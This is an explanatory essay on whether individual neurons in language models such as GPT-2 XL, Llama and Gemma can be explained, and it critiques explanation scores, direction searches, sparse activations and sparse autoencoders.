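Liu and colleagues' counts don't support their description of neurons in deeper layers as increasingly polysemantic. Llama's count is lower in layer 31 than in layer 5, and the other two models' counts barely change. If GPT-2 XL is similar, its later layers score worse for a reason other than increased polysemanticity, such as a greater dependence on context.

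The counts are rough because they depend on how finely the second model splits an explanation and how readily the third merges the pieces. The difference between Llama and Gemma could therefore partly come from the method. NeuronScope also starts from strongly activating text, so it may miss weak triggers, as OpenAI's method did.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives an example from GPT-2 XL. Its descriptions of neuron 3815 in layer 47 cover quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. PRISM measures how similar a neuron's descriptions are to one another and treats low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity. By that measure, this neuron is highly polysemantic.

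The first two descriptions might just be common settings for the third, though, since "a couple of weeks" and "a wonderful experience" both contain an indefinite article before a noun. A method that always writes several descriptions will do so even for a neuron with one trigger, so its output alone doesn't show that the triggers are separate. One test would be to check whether the neuron is active on "three weeks" and "my experience was wonderful", which have no indefinite article.

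### What the weaker activations do

Most neurons may not have just a handful of triggers. Gurnee and colleagues studied GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M, another small language model, and compared the roughly 1% to 4% of neurons that recur in models trained from different random seeds with the rest. Before the activation function, the recurring neurons' values were usually negative but occasionally very positive, as you would expect of a neuron that stays off until one particular thing appears.

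For the other 95% or more of neurons, the values before the activation function had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of about 3, the same as a normal distribution. A sum of many small, independent influences tends to have this shape. A typical neuron might therefore be a weighted sum of dozens of weak influences, with no short list of triggers. That would fit the large values of $k$ in the calculation above, although influences this weak are not triggers in the usual sense.

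A neuron with a bell-shaped distribution could still have a clear meaning at the top of its range. The comparison across seeds also didn't include GPT-2 XL. But the neurons that recurred across seeds usually had clear interpretations, so a few percent is a plausible rough figure for the share of neurons in small GPT-2 models that are meaningful individually. OpenAI's explanations reached 0.8 for a smaller share of GPT-2 XL's neurons, but recurring across seeds and reaching that score need not always pick out the same kind of neuron.

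Weak activations would matter less if they had little effect on the model's output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the accuracy and loss changed on each image in a validation set. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the size of the changes:

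| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 100 images matters nearly eight times as much as an average image, but together they account for very little because there are so few of them. GPT-4 wrote its explanations from an even smaller share of the data, about 0.008% of the text by Lee and colleagues' count.

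One neuron in ResNet-50's last group of layers activates strongly for snow and skiing and less strongly for dog-like animals. An explanation based on the images that activate it most would miss the animals. Another neuron responds to birds at all activation levels, but the kind of bird varies with the level, so weak activations don't always mean that a neuron has a second trigger.

The figures may not carry over to GPT-2 XL. GELU leaves many language-model neurons near zero on much of the text, which should concentrate their effects in fewer places. The measure also sums the size of every change, helpful or harmful, so thousands of tiny changes on unrelated images can make up a large share.

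To address this, the researchers explain a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The explanation for the snow neuron begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Across the neurons they tested, these explanations had ablation scores more than three times as high as those from existing methods. The calculation for equal triggers suggests why a list helps. An explanation that names $m$ of $k$ triggers scores about $\sqrt{m/k}$ on random text, so naming all four triggers of a neuron rather than one raises the score from 0.5 to 1. OpenAI's one-sentence format gave GPT-4 little room to list several triggers.

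### Searching for directions in layer 10

A polysemantic neuron may mix concepts that a combination of neurons can separate. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 on days of the week and 2 on citations, and another has 1 on days and 3 on citations. Neither is easy to explain. But if you multiply the first by 3 and the second by −2 and add the results, you get a direction with an activation of 4 on days and 0 on citations.

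Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with the idea of searching for such directions and with all the experiments on it. Atkinson and Feucht describe the procedure. It starts with a random direction and repeats two steps:

1. GPT-4 explains the direction from text that activates it and simulates its activations, just as it would for a neuron.
2. The search changes the direction's weights to raise the explanation score, while the simulated activations stay fixed.

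The second step works because the score is a smooth function of the weights once GPT-4's predictions are fixed. The search can therefore calculate which small change to the weights would raise the score fastest without running another GPT-4 simulation. GPT-4 then explains the changed direction, and the cycle repeats.

In layer 10, the directions averaged a top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The simulations account for about 52% of the variance for the average direction, but only about 2% for the average neuron. Only around 1.5% of GPT-2 XL's neurons score as high as the average direction. GPT-4 can evidently write and apply good explanations for some units, so a weak explainer or simulator can't be the only reason neurons score badly.

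It's much less clear that these directions are the model's real units, because the search looked for high scores. Let $\theta$ be the direction's weights, $\mathbf{c}$ the covariances between each neuron and the simulated activations, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the neurons. With the simulated activations fixed,

$$\rho(\theta) = \frac{\theta^{\top}\mathbf{c}}{\sigma_s\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{best}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{c}$$

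when $\Sigma$ can be inverted. The best direction is the solution to an ordinary linear regression. In other words, the second step fits the layer's 6,400 neurons to whatever GPT-4 predicted from its explanation.

With that many weights, a regression on ten excerpts, which contain only 640 tokens, could usually match any set of predictions perfectly, including nonsense. A score on fresh text guards against this, but even a high score wouldn't show that later layers use the direction, which is a more basic problem. If GPT-4 explains a direction as "days of the week", the search only needs to find a combination of neurons that tracks days of the week. Layer 10 surely contains that information somewhere, whether or not later layers use that direction.

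The search also favours concepts that GPT-4 can easily name and simulate. A direction that detects a subtle feature of an argument would score badly at first, and the next step might move it towards something simpler. The average score of 0.718 is therefore weak evidence of how many of the layer's features have short explanations. Repeated searches might also find the same easy concepts.

The comparison with 0.147 isn't quite fair either, because the search adjusted the directions to suit their explanations, while the neurons were left as they were. A useful control would be to run the same search on a model with random weights, since its layers still carry information about the current token. If the search found directions there that scored 0.7, the high scores in GPT-2 XL would mostly be due to the search.

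Even if the directions are real units, they don't establish superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways for a neuron to look polysemantic: a modest number of perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons, features that the model represents non-linearly, and compositional representations. Layer 10 has 6,400 neurons, so showing that it stores more features than neurons would require finding more than 6,400 distinct directions that the model uses. An average score over the directions from a search doesn't show that there are that many.

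### Training a model with a different activation function

OpenAI also raised explanation scores by training models with different activation functions, though its announcement gives no figures for the improvement. Bills and colleagues credit Jeff Wu with running these experiments and Gabriel Goh with suggesting a sparse activation function, which leaves most of a layer's neurons at zero on any given token. Pichat and colleagues also report that scores rose with sparsity.

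In one respect, this is better evidence than the direction search, because the models weren't trained to get high explanation scores.

That still doesn't show that the neurons became monosemantic. A neuron that is rarely active has fewer opportunities to respond to unrelated things, but it is less likely to be active in the five random excerpts. That alone can raise a top-and-random score, as with the citation and cooking neuron. A higher random-only score would be more convincing if the sample contained enough activity to measure. A sparse activation function may also make the model worse at predicting text, and part of the improvement might then come from neurons that do simpler things.

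### Whether to give up on neurons

The usual alternative to neurons is a large set of learned directions. *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* reports that sparse coding, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, produced features that scored higher than every baseline tested on Pythia-70M under OpenAI's protocol.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the learned features contributing most to total activation were the hardest to interpret and the most redundant. An average over all features hides this because it gives a rarely used feature the same weight as one used on nearly every token. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features made up 7.8% of the activation, even though the autoencoders had between 4,000 and 128,000 features.

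Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) doubt that directions are the right unit. They argue that a direction can't describe how a network uses its non-linearities, and that many combinations of neurons are polysemantic too. If they are right, even a perfect search for directions in layer 10 would miss part of what the layer does.

There is also a case for continuing to study neurons, although the main recent example, *Do We Need Sparsity Afterall*, is a forum post that describes its results as highly experimental. It accepts that most MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B are polysemantic and that looking at their activations usually reveals little, but ranks them instead by their effect on a particular choice. The method compares two prompts that differ in one small respect and multiplies the change in each neuron's activation by the gradient to estimate its effect on the output. If an activation rises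 from 0.5 to 2.5 and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the score of the relevant answer, the neuron's estimated effect is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

This ranking picks out a small set of neurons with large effects. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, the fuller version of the post, reports that the effects hold up against controls with random neurons, reversed signs and different positions. By comparison, GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons were mostly no better than chance at finding groups of neurons that would change an answer.

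The post's neurons often have functions such as selecting between answers or suppressing generic words, rather than representing a clear concept. They also look polysemantic when you examine one prompt at a time. A neuron can therefore help explain what produced a particular answer even if no short description fits the text that activates it. OpenAI's explanation score measures only how well such a description fits.
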